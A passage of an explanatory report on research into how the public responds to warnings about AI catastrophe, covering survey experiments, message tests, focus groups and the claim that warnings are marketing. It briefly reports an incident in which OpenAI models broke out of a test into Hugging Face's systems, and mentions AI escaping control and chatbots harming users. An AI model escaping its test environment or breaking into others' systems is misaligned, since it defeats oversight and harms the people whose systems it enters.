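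Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. The gloomy article lowered the average rating by 0.80 and the hopeful one raised it by 0.40. On whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the gloomy article moved the answer down by 0.67 and the hopeful one moved it up by 0.24. The gloomy article therefore shifted readers two to three times as far as the hopeful one. It also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 and reduced faith that science can overcome problems by 0.22, while the hopeful article changed neither.

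A shift of 0.80 covers about 13% of the distance from 1 to 7, while the largest effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on the five-point scale covered 7%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the gloomy article dealt mostly with everyday life, not extinction. The article also combined many arguments, so it is unclear which ones caused the shift.

The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article to read, so this rule could not remove impatient people from it, which may explain part of the gap between the groups. The figures also describe only people who read the text, which not every newspaper reader does. A much shorter warning had a much smaller effect in an earlier experiment, published in 2021. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message and 55% among those who read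 one sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

Specialists may be harder to persuade, since they already have opinions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. These were a piece by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's *Wired* article, then nearly 25 years old; a vivid scenario of the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, as a baseline, an ordinary news story that did not discuss extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

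Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Field suggests that specialists hold settled worldviews that a short text won't shift, but the sample is too small to establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of roughly one point or more on a five-point scale. The effects in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were about a quarter of that, so Field's study would probably have missed effects that small. The result does rule out the idea that a good essay immediately changes most experts' minds.

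### Asking the same people twice

The other studies asked people to estimate the risk, showed them a warning and asked again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* indicates what this method can produce by itself. AI Impacts asked about 500 Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one short argument, and repeated the question. 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

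One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which AI Impacts introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music. It raised estimates less than most of the others did, yet readers rated it the third most compelling, and overall its results looked much like the rest. Some of the changes in estimates were also noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. A rise of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that anyone was persuaded.

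The Existential Risk Observatory found larger rises. In its first round, ten groups of 50 people from the United States and the Netherlands each saw one article or video about the danger from AI. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, seven more groups of 50, all American, saw other items, and each group's mean rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

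Every group in the second round moved the same way, so the articles and videos probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain without a comparison group. Participants had just seen a report about AI wiping out humanity when the Observatory asked again how likely that was, and most could guess which answer would make the exercise a success. Psychologists call the pressure to give that answer experimenter demand. People can yield to it without lying, since someone with no firm opinion may take the report as a hint about what number is reasonable.

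A mean can also rise because a few people change their answers a lot. If five members of a group of 50 go from 10% to 80% and the other 45 don't move, the mean rises by seven points. Something like this seems to have happened in the second round, in which the medians for several items rose much less than the medians for the others.

The Observatory's measure of awareness has different weaknesses. It counted people as more aware if, after seeing the item, they added AI to their list of three possible causes of extinction or moved it up the list. On average, 40% did so in the first round, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Anyone who moved AI down the list counted as unaffected, so random changes of mind could only raise the result. Naming AI a few minutes after watching a video about it also shows that a person remembers the video, not that they believe it.

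At Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026, by contrast, the median makes the change look bigger. It rose by 20 points, while the mean among the 89 matched attendees rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares had people choose one of seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle answer of the 89, so one person moving from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range can raise it from 50% to 70%. Ranges also hide some changes and inflate others. A person who goes from 42% to 58% is recorded as unchanged, while one who goes from 59% to 61% is recorded as gaining 20 points.

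Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who said they had heard "a little" about the subject before. Nine of them raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. The mean rose by three points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and eight did not change them.

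An argument plausibly has more effect on people who haven't heard it, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people impressed by the talk might have underestimated how much they had known. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend are also likelier to listen closely and be open to the conclusion, which can affect the size of the shift.

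Kestin, who chaired the discussion, put counterarguments to Soares, including that AI trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human goals. This made the event a fairer test than a one-sided lecture. However, 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If they tended to be less impressed by the discussion, the rise among those who answered both overstates the change across the whole audience.

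### How long does it last?

None of these studies questioned its participants again later. The closest thing to a follow-up on AI risk is a set of interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022, whom the interviewer emailed five or six months afterwards. About half reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. These figures are probably high, because the interviews were long individual conversations and the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject.

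*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, a paper on survey experiments in general, gives three reasons a measured change in opinion might disappear. Participants may forget the message, or they may come across opposing messages in the following weeks. The change may also reflect experimenter demand, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want. That influence ends when they leave the experiment, and if it explains the result, their opinions never changed.

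Researchers have measured how fast persuasion fades on other political subjects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave people opinion pieces in randomised experiments and found shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points on the policies discussed. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the gap between readers and non-readers shrank by about half within ten days, then hardly changed up to day 30. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that when people discussed British politics with a chatbot arguing for a position, 36% to 42% of the effect on their views remained a month later.

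Most of a persuader's effect on people's views fades with time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up of 2,782 people in Britain five to ten months after they had discussed a policy with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

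If the Observatory's rise of 6.8 points was entirely real and faded like the effect of the opinion pieces, 3.4 points would remain after a month. If it instead faded like the effect of the AI conversations, about one point would remain after ten months. These figures are only a guide, because people may remember a warning about extinction better than an argument about housing or tax, or may find it easier to put out of their minds.

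Counterarguments and later events can also change how people respond to a warning. In the first, small round of its survey, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. Outside an experiment, readers of a catastrophe forecast can find a rebuttal within minutes. Events can have the opposite effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a real hacking incident persuaded focus groups after warnings from company heads had failed to persuade conservatives.

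Repeated warnings could keep people's opinions changed even if the effect of each warning fades. Suppose a woman hears one warning a month, each warning raises her estimate of the risk by six points, and 40% of any rise remains a month later. Her estimate would eventually swing between four and ten points above its starting level. This assumes that the effects add up and fade at a constant rate, but the effects of the opinion pieces did not fade at a constant rate. Nobody has measured how the effects of repeated warnings about AI add up, or what happens when people hear rebuttals just as often.

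## Which warnings persuade people, and which put them off?

Most experiments on catastrophe forecasts compare a warning with no warning, but a campaigner who can afford one advertisement must choose between warnings. She needs to know whether to talk about jobs or extinction, whether to frighten people or give them hope, and whom to quote.

### Eighteen messages in one contest

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages were of similar length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

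The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. The person picked the most and least compelling of the four, so they couldn't call every message very persuasive. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the percentage of appearances in which people picked it as best and subtract the percentage in which they picked it as worst. A message would score about zero if people chose at random, and +20 if they picked it as best 35% of the time and as worst 15% of the time.

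Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children second, with the three messages about children scoring most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction scored lowest. Much of the low score for mental health came from one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can lower the score of a whole theme, and this could also have happened to extinction.

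Each MaxDiff question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero, and a message can score below zero even if it persuades people. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 10% after a message about extinction and 12% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it doubled the number of signatures. MaxDiff can rank messages, but it can't show how much each one helps or hurts.

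People were also predicting their own reactions, which they do badly, as the high ratings for AI Impacts' dummy argument about music showed. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to change people's opinions and get them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Across 17,950 responses, they found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most action. The chatbots could reply to people, so the result may not apply to a sentence read on a screen, but it is a reason not to assume that the warnings people rate most compelling are the most likely to make them act.

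In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about losing jobs to AI but rarely connected it with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation and a third at the agency Blue State, and they ran the test to find messages that would mobilise the public. They don't dismiss the danger of extinction. They hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

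Their summary calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the body of the paper shows that it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Campaigners have repeated the summary's claim. Ben, who works in communications for non-profits, used it on the Effective Altruism Forum to argue for a body that would research messages about AI safety and share them freely. He also pointed out that the ranking comes from a single report arguing for one strategy.

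The MaxDiff test also left out the three concerns that people rated highest in another survey that month. Travis M. asked 403 people to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 to 4, one at a time (*Study Report*, Clearer Thinking website). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top, followed by jobs. Every concern, including superintelligence, averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), except the possibility that AI itself might suffer. So people can worry about superintelligence and still choose a message about something else.

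### Examples that come easily to mind

Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute the strength of present-day harms to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1973. They asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first, because words that start with K are easier to think of, although K is more common in third place.

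Warnings about AI may be more persuasive when people can recall an example of the harm, such as a teenager harmed by a chatbot, and there is no example of AI killing everyone. Google searches are consistent with this explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, and that an international AI safety summit that November had little effect. Searches about AI and suicide rose much further in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. But searches closely follow the news, so they may reflect news coverage more than lasting concern.

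*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to contradict the researchers, because it affected public opinion although a full nuclear war had never happened. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a warning about the end of civilisation can work when people can already picture a smaller disaster.

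Stories can also help people picture the risks. Tabi Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Each story came in two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave the number of people affected. Concern about AI rose after every story, but it rose more after the single-victim versions.

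Ward's team wrote that readers found stories about one victim more vivid than stories with statistics, but a chart caption reads "LESS vivid". The caption is almost certainly a mistake. The team coded stories about one victim as 1 and stories with statistics as 2, and got a coefficient of −0.06, so using statistics instead of one victim lowered concern by 0.06 points. Most of that drop came with lower ratings of vividness.

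The effect is also very small. A difference of 0.06 is equivalent to six readers in every hundred moving up one point and the rest not moving. Ward and colleagues concluded that vividness fully explained the effect, but in their figures it accounts for only about two-thirds (0.04 of the 0.06), and the remaining third was too small to distinguish from zero. They measured how vivid people found each story but did not vary vividness separately, so readers who were already more concerned may have found the stories more vivid.

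The most compelling of the four stories was an invented one, set in the future, about one victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The other three came from news reports. A writer who wants people to picture a catastrophe can therefore describe what happens to one person in it, which *AI 2027* does not do in its extinction ending.

### Threats and remedies

Psychologists have studied frightening messages about smoking, disease and road accidents for decades. In the best-known theory, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992, listeners first judge how serious a threat is and whether it could reach them. If they think it could, they ask whether any remedy works and whether they can carry it out. If they find one, they try to deal with the danger, but otherwise they deal with their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating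 them.

In a 1965 experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues showed that the remedy matters. They gave students leaflets about tetanus, some of them frightening. The frightening leaflets made students more worried, but only about 3% of those who got a warning alone went for a vaccination. About 28% went when the leaflet also included a map to the clinic and a request to plan a visit. A 2015 review that pooled 248 samples found that frightening messages usually work, that they work better with a remedy, and that none clearly backfired. This is good evidence for the first half of Witte's theory, but it gives little support to the idea that fear without a remedy drives people into denial.

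Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford came closest to testing which warnings about AI persuade people. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article described promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

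| Question | Article with the strongest effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the risk from AI (1 to 7)? | Fear, then mixed, then hope | Significant differences between the groups |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | Hope | All three beat the control group, but did not differ significantly from one another |
| Should there be a six-month pause? | Fear | Support rose with fear and fell with hope |
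| Will you read or talk about the risk? | Fear and hope | Both beat the control group by a small amount |

The fear article raised the share of people who rated the risk at the maximum of 7 from 2% to 9%, or from 6 people to 27 in groups of 300. It also cut the share who gave the minimum of 1 to about a third of the control group's. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

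A summary of the study posted under Roniger's account overstates the result when it says that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be chance. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, as Witte's theory predicts, though people who already like regulation may also be more likely to think it works. Readers who felt more fear also supported regulation more, so the study doesn't show that campaigners should avoid frightening people.

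Roniger wrote one article per emotion, so any other difference between the texts could explain the results. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

American party politics offers a more elaborate mix of threat and remedy. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on survey experiments with more than 1,000 political videos and reports that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than those on other topics did. The example it prints opens with the claim that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, protected income of up to $250,000, health care and housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

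*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that once gave its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists", objects that research on AI and employment comes nowhere near such a figure and that Blue Rose was "optimizing disinformation". Accuracy matters for anyone who wants to copy the method, since people may stop listening once they learn that a number was wrong. Using the result as evidence for Witte's theory is also a problem, because the videos were scored on votes, not on concern about AI, and a promise of free health care could win votes without any threat.

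People may also support a remedy without being warned first. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. With agreement that high, a warning can't persuade many more people. It might still make the issue matter more to those who already agree, which a question about agreement doesn't measure.

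In the same survey, support for a ban depended on the alternative. Voters preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. A campaign that proposes only a halt to development, like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, could therefore have the support of most voters until someone offers them a milder rule.

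### Company chiefs and a real break-in

In July and August 2026, Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences persuade them or put them off.

To persuade listeners to fear a catastrophe, the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies building AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August groups met, details emerged of an incident in which OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Engagious replaced the three executives' warnings with that story. Most people in the groups had not heard it, and many were horrified. The report describes "a sizable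 persuasive effect", and conservatives grudgingly accepted that the government should step in.

The availability heuristic would predict this, since the story gave people an example of AI doing something they had seen only in films. They began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The Argument had reported a similar view from two pollsters, who thought AI's dangers would stay theoretical for voters until something happened in their own lives. One of them worried that a crisis would be what made the issue important.

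Distrust of the industry probably also hurt the first script. In a survey of 2,716 people in March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 67% distrusted leaders in government and technology who say AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 26% trusted them. People who doubt the industry's reassurances have little reason to believe its warnings. Distrust doesn't explain why liberals found the chiefs more convincing than conservatives did.

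These were small focus groups, and Engagious does not report the number of participants, the dial scores or the sponsor. Such groups usually have about ten members each, so the whole exercise may have involved fewer people than a single condition in Roniger's experiment. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. The different wording, different people or a few more weeks of bad news about AI could each have contributed to the result. It is worth testing in an experiment that randomly assigns a few thousand people to hear either the chiefs or the break-in, with everything else the same.

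Participants in the July groups supported all six policies in the script, including a "kill switch" and a duty to report dangerous incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, which fits Witte's point that people want a remedy they can see working. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey or that officials would enforce the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

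### What loses listeners

Some warnings failed because listeners did not think the warnings applied to them. People in the July groups who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they worried about what it was doing to children.

Other warnings failed because they invited a comparison. The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) 2023 statement grouped extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, from Rethink Priorities, reports a poll in which 59% of people agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36%, or about 9% of everyone polled, said other priorities were more important, and many of them named climate change. A list of global priorities leads some people to check whether their own is on it, though the poll doesn't show whether they would have agreed with a statement that made no comparison.

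People can disbelieve hopeful messages too. Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. People did not believe many of its claims, including that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or make an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Roniger's hope article did better, but the hope it offered was that people could bring a dangerous technology under control.

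### Has 2026 overturned the ranking?

The MaxDiff test was run in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face break-in became a talking point, and no one appears to have repeated it since. Its main lesson still seems to hold in practice. The script that worked best for Engagious in August opened with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy before moving on to the break-in and to AI that might threaten humanity. The test ranked extinction as a subject by itself, whereas the later groups suggest that people will listen to a warning about catastrophe if it follows present-day problems and a real example. If so, extinction is a poor subject to open with but not necessarily one to leave out.

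Some recent evidence supports blunt extinction messages. Kestin and Soares found that people gave higher estimates of the risk after Soares's Harvard talk, especially if they were new to the subject. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, had 100 people read short explanations of the dangers of AI and reports that their concern and their support for regulation rose. Soares was presenting his own book at the talk, and Wilson wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. Neither test compared a blunt message with a gentler one or with one about jobs. The results suggest that blunt warnings can move people who agree to hear them out, even though extinction comes last when people choose between messages at a glance.

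Polls show no large or sudden rise in concern about AI. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls up to 2025 were concerned about losing control of it. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules. In Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, between 60% and 65% agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. These polls could miss a modest rise, because they asked different people different questions.

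## Why do many people discount the warnings?

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed. Some gave more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What people wrote, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
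| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change will get us first |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are the bigger danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take down my text messages |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | It only does what someone programs it to do |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | It has no emotions, so why would it take over? |
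| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | How could it do anything physical? |

Many of these people still thought AI could be harmful. Some who rejected the idea of extinction wanted careful monitoring, and some who named other priorities objected only to the comparison with nuclear war. About 43% of the younger half named other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half.

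The "not yet" answers puzzled Rethink Priorities. Many people reasoned that because AI could not cause extinction in 2023, nobody needed to worry about it that year. That conclusion also depends on believing that AI won't become dangerous soon, or that there will be time to act when it does. One person did give a reason for doubting the dates. They had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and nothing had happened in the 39 years since.

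Rethink Priorities warned that the reasons people give for discounting the warnings may be rationalisations, since people often don't know why they hold an opinion. A person might also have several reasons and still disagree after someone answers the one they gave. Psychologists, campaigners and critics have therefore proposed explanations beyond the stated reasons.

### Thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues set out in 1986, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why people notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then dismiss it. They cite research on cancer care showing that people avoid talking about death even with those they love. They also suggest that people who work on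 AI safety are unusual in being able to think about extinction and carry on, and so misjudge how others will react.

Their evidence is about death in general, not AI, and some of it has been challenged. In a classic 1994 experiment, writing about their own death made Americans harsher towards a critic of their country. In 2022, a group of 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants reported that it could not reproduce this result, though the theory's defenders dispute the analysis.

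People can also think about human extinction, and they readily answer questions about it. In the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), the researcher Stefan Schubert describes a preliminary study in which most people judged human extinction to be very bad and wanted governments to spend money on preventing it. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes the psychologist Matthew Billet, who found belief in the end of the world "surprisingly common across America", though a believer who expects God to save the faithful is not imagining quite the same thing as extinction.

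Avoidance may still decide who hears the argument at all. Surveys and experiments put the message in front of people, so they can't detect those who would have scrolled past it. Gowers, the mathematician who put off reading about extinction risk, is a clear case of avoidance, though he feared having to do something about it. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* reports that most people first respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after long thought. That report reflects a campaign group's experience, and people also ridicule claims that they have good reason to think silly.

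### Nothing to compare it with

In 1977 the psychologist T. B. Rogers and his colleagues showed that people remember a word better if they have just considered whether it describes them. Trippenbach and colleagues use this self-reference effect to explain why people discount some warnings about AI. A parent can imagine losing a child to a chatbot's bad influence, but nobody has known anyone "disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines". They think accepting such a danger feels like a leap of faith, however good the logic, and that people's poor intuition for exponential growth makes the danger even harder to accept.

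The original effect concerns memory, and people can remember a warning without believing it. Several of the comments Rethink Priorities collected fit the wider claim, because they give more weight to dangers that are already happening. But the commenters also took nuclear war seriously, and half of them were 30 or younger, too young to remember the Cold War.

The comments also suggest that people's own experience of AI may have reassured them. The person who complained about Siri had used AI and seen it fail. Another thought companies clearly controlled their systems, because chatbots refused to write illegal or sexual material. If people judge the danger by the AI they know, their doubts about the warnings should weaken as products improve and as the failures in the news get worse. The focus groups that were horrified by the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 provide a little evidence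 for this.

### Killer robots

Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help audiences picture machines out of control, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that they also lead people to group the subject with superhero villains. Sceptical journalists also link the subject to fiction. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggests that a person's view may depend on how deeply they absorbed those two films. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that a long history of stories about intelligent machines has prepared people to be awed, and that the industry has benefited from this.

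Only 2.9% of the doubters in 2023, or about ten people, mentioned science fiction, but its influence could be wider. People who said that AI has no feelings, or would need a body, were responding to the film version of the danger, in which a robot comes to hate its makers. Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous without having feelings about anyone. Films may also have helped the warnings, since people in the August focus groups cited *2001: A Space Odyssey* to explain what frightened them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a film makes people more or less willing to believe a forecast.

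### Is the alarm an advertisement?

The most widespread suspicion among commentators is that AI companies warn about their products in order to sell them. People can believe this without knowing any computer science, and those who believe it see every new warning as further evidence.

Some critics discount the warnings as marketing. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), the communication professor Serazio reasons that companies asking for record sums must appear to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. Software that powerful could presumably also handle everyday tasks such as email. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that disaster stories win press coverage and impress investors. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales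 Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who predict extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important, while the damage AI already does goes unnoticed. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in an interview carried by Iowa PBS, called the practice "doom trolling". Others call it "criti-hype", which Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology.

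The Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release, then released it, and that the main result was more curiosity about the company. The column also cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting a weakness makes an argument more persuasive, especially to sceptical people.

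Some critics also think AI companies use the warnings to shape regulation in their own interest, but they disagree about whether the companies want stricter or looser rules. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all*, calls "we might kill you" a great way to regulate competitors out of existence. If a law made every developer spend $20 million a year on safety audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, but a start-up with $40 million would spend half. However, Griffin, in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, thinks the companies use their warnings to ask for looser rules.

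In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) disputes the idea that the warnings are marketing, replying that nobody sells microwaves by announcing that they might wipe out the human race. He also quotes a 2016 profile in which Sam Altman described his stock of guns, gold and gas masks for disasters that included an AI attack. The profile appeared six years before ChatGPT, so Altman was alarmed before he had a chatbot to sell. *Superintelligence* is older than the profile, and its author had no AI company.

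*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that most executives of the largest technology companies played down or dismissed the risk of extinction, and that the warnings came from specialised firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is evidence against an industry-wide plot to sell AI through fear, since one would expect the biggest sellers to take part. It counts less against the same suspicion about the specialised firms, which had more need to convince investors that AI would change everything.

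Fear of AI can also hurt the companies that build it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would-be investors about AI backlash* relays a CNBC report that the company planned to list public hostility as a key risk to its business. An investment analyst told the Los Angeles Times that investors had every reason to doubt whether a company with misbehaving models could keep growing. Some people who warn about AI have also given up money to do so.

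Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it, but he does not claim that the warnings are lies. Prasad says he has no doubt that the speakers believe what they say. In this version of the argument, which is the most defensible one, a warning's sales value is a good reason to want evidence from outside the companies. It is not a reason to think the warning false, because a true warning about a powerful product would advertise its power just as well.

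It is unclear how many ordinary people share the suspicion. Rethink Priorities did not report it as a theme among the doubters it surveyed in 2023, but the companies were less prominent then. The 2026 columnists are not a representative sample of the public.

### Softer words before the share sale

In the spring of 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, reporters noticed their chief executives sounding calmer about AI's effect on jobs. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, reported the change in Fortune on 26 May. Altman had told the head of an Australian bank that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects. Amodei, who had warned of heavy job losses, now said that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and that part would grow. The Wall Street Journal also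 reported the change on 11 June, and Axios pointed out on 30 June that it coincided with the preparations to sell shares.

These statements were about jobs, not extinction, and the reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Altman added that the danger might still arrive. Rogelberg wrote that Amodei had once said AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, but Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, gives the forecast as half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, a much smaller number. Although some at Anthropic softened their warnings, co-founder Chris Olah repeated the warnings at the Vatican that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

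The share sales are one of several possible causes of the softening. Altman said the job losses he had expected had not happened, and Rogelberg cites Yale research that found little change in the jobs most exposed to AI. In April, after personal attacks on industry leaders, OpenAI's policy chief had already asked them to tone down their language. An MIT economist quoted in Tech Brew's *The AI job loss flip-flop* thought it "simply bad business" to say that your product will destroy the economy. If he is right, the softening is evidence against the argument that the warnings are marketing, because companies about to face investors would make more use of a message that helped them sell.

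Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. But American companies have a legal motive to list every danger they can think of, since investors can sue over a risk that a filing left out. The risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words. The filing is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is either advertising itself or admitting to a real danger, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that Anthropic also suggests in the filing that it is the company best placed to handle the danger.

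### A scholar's case, one year later

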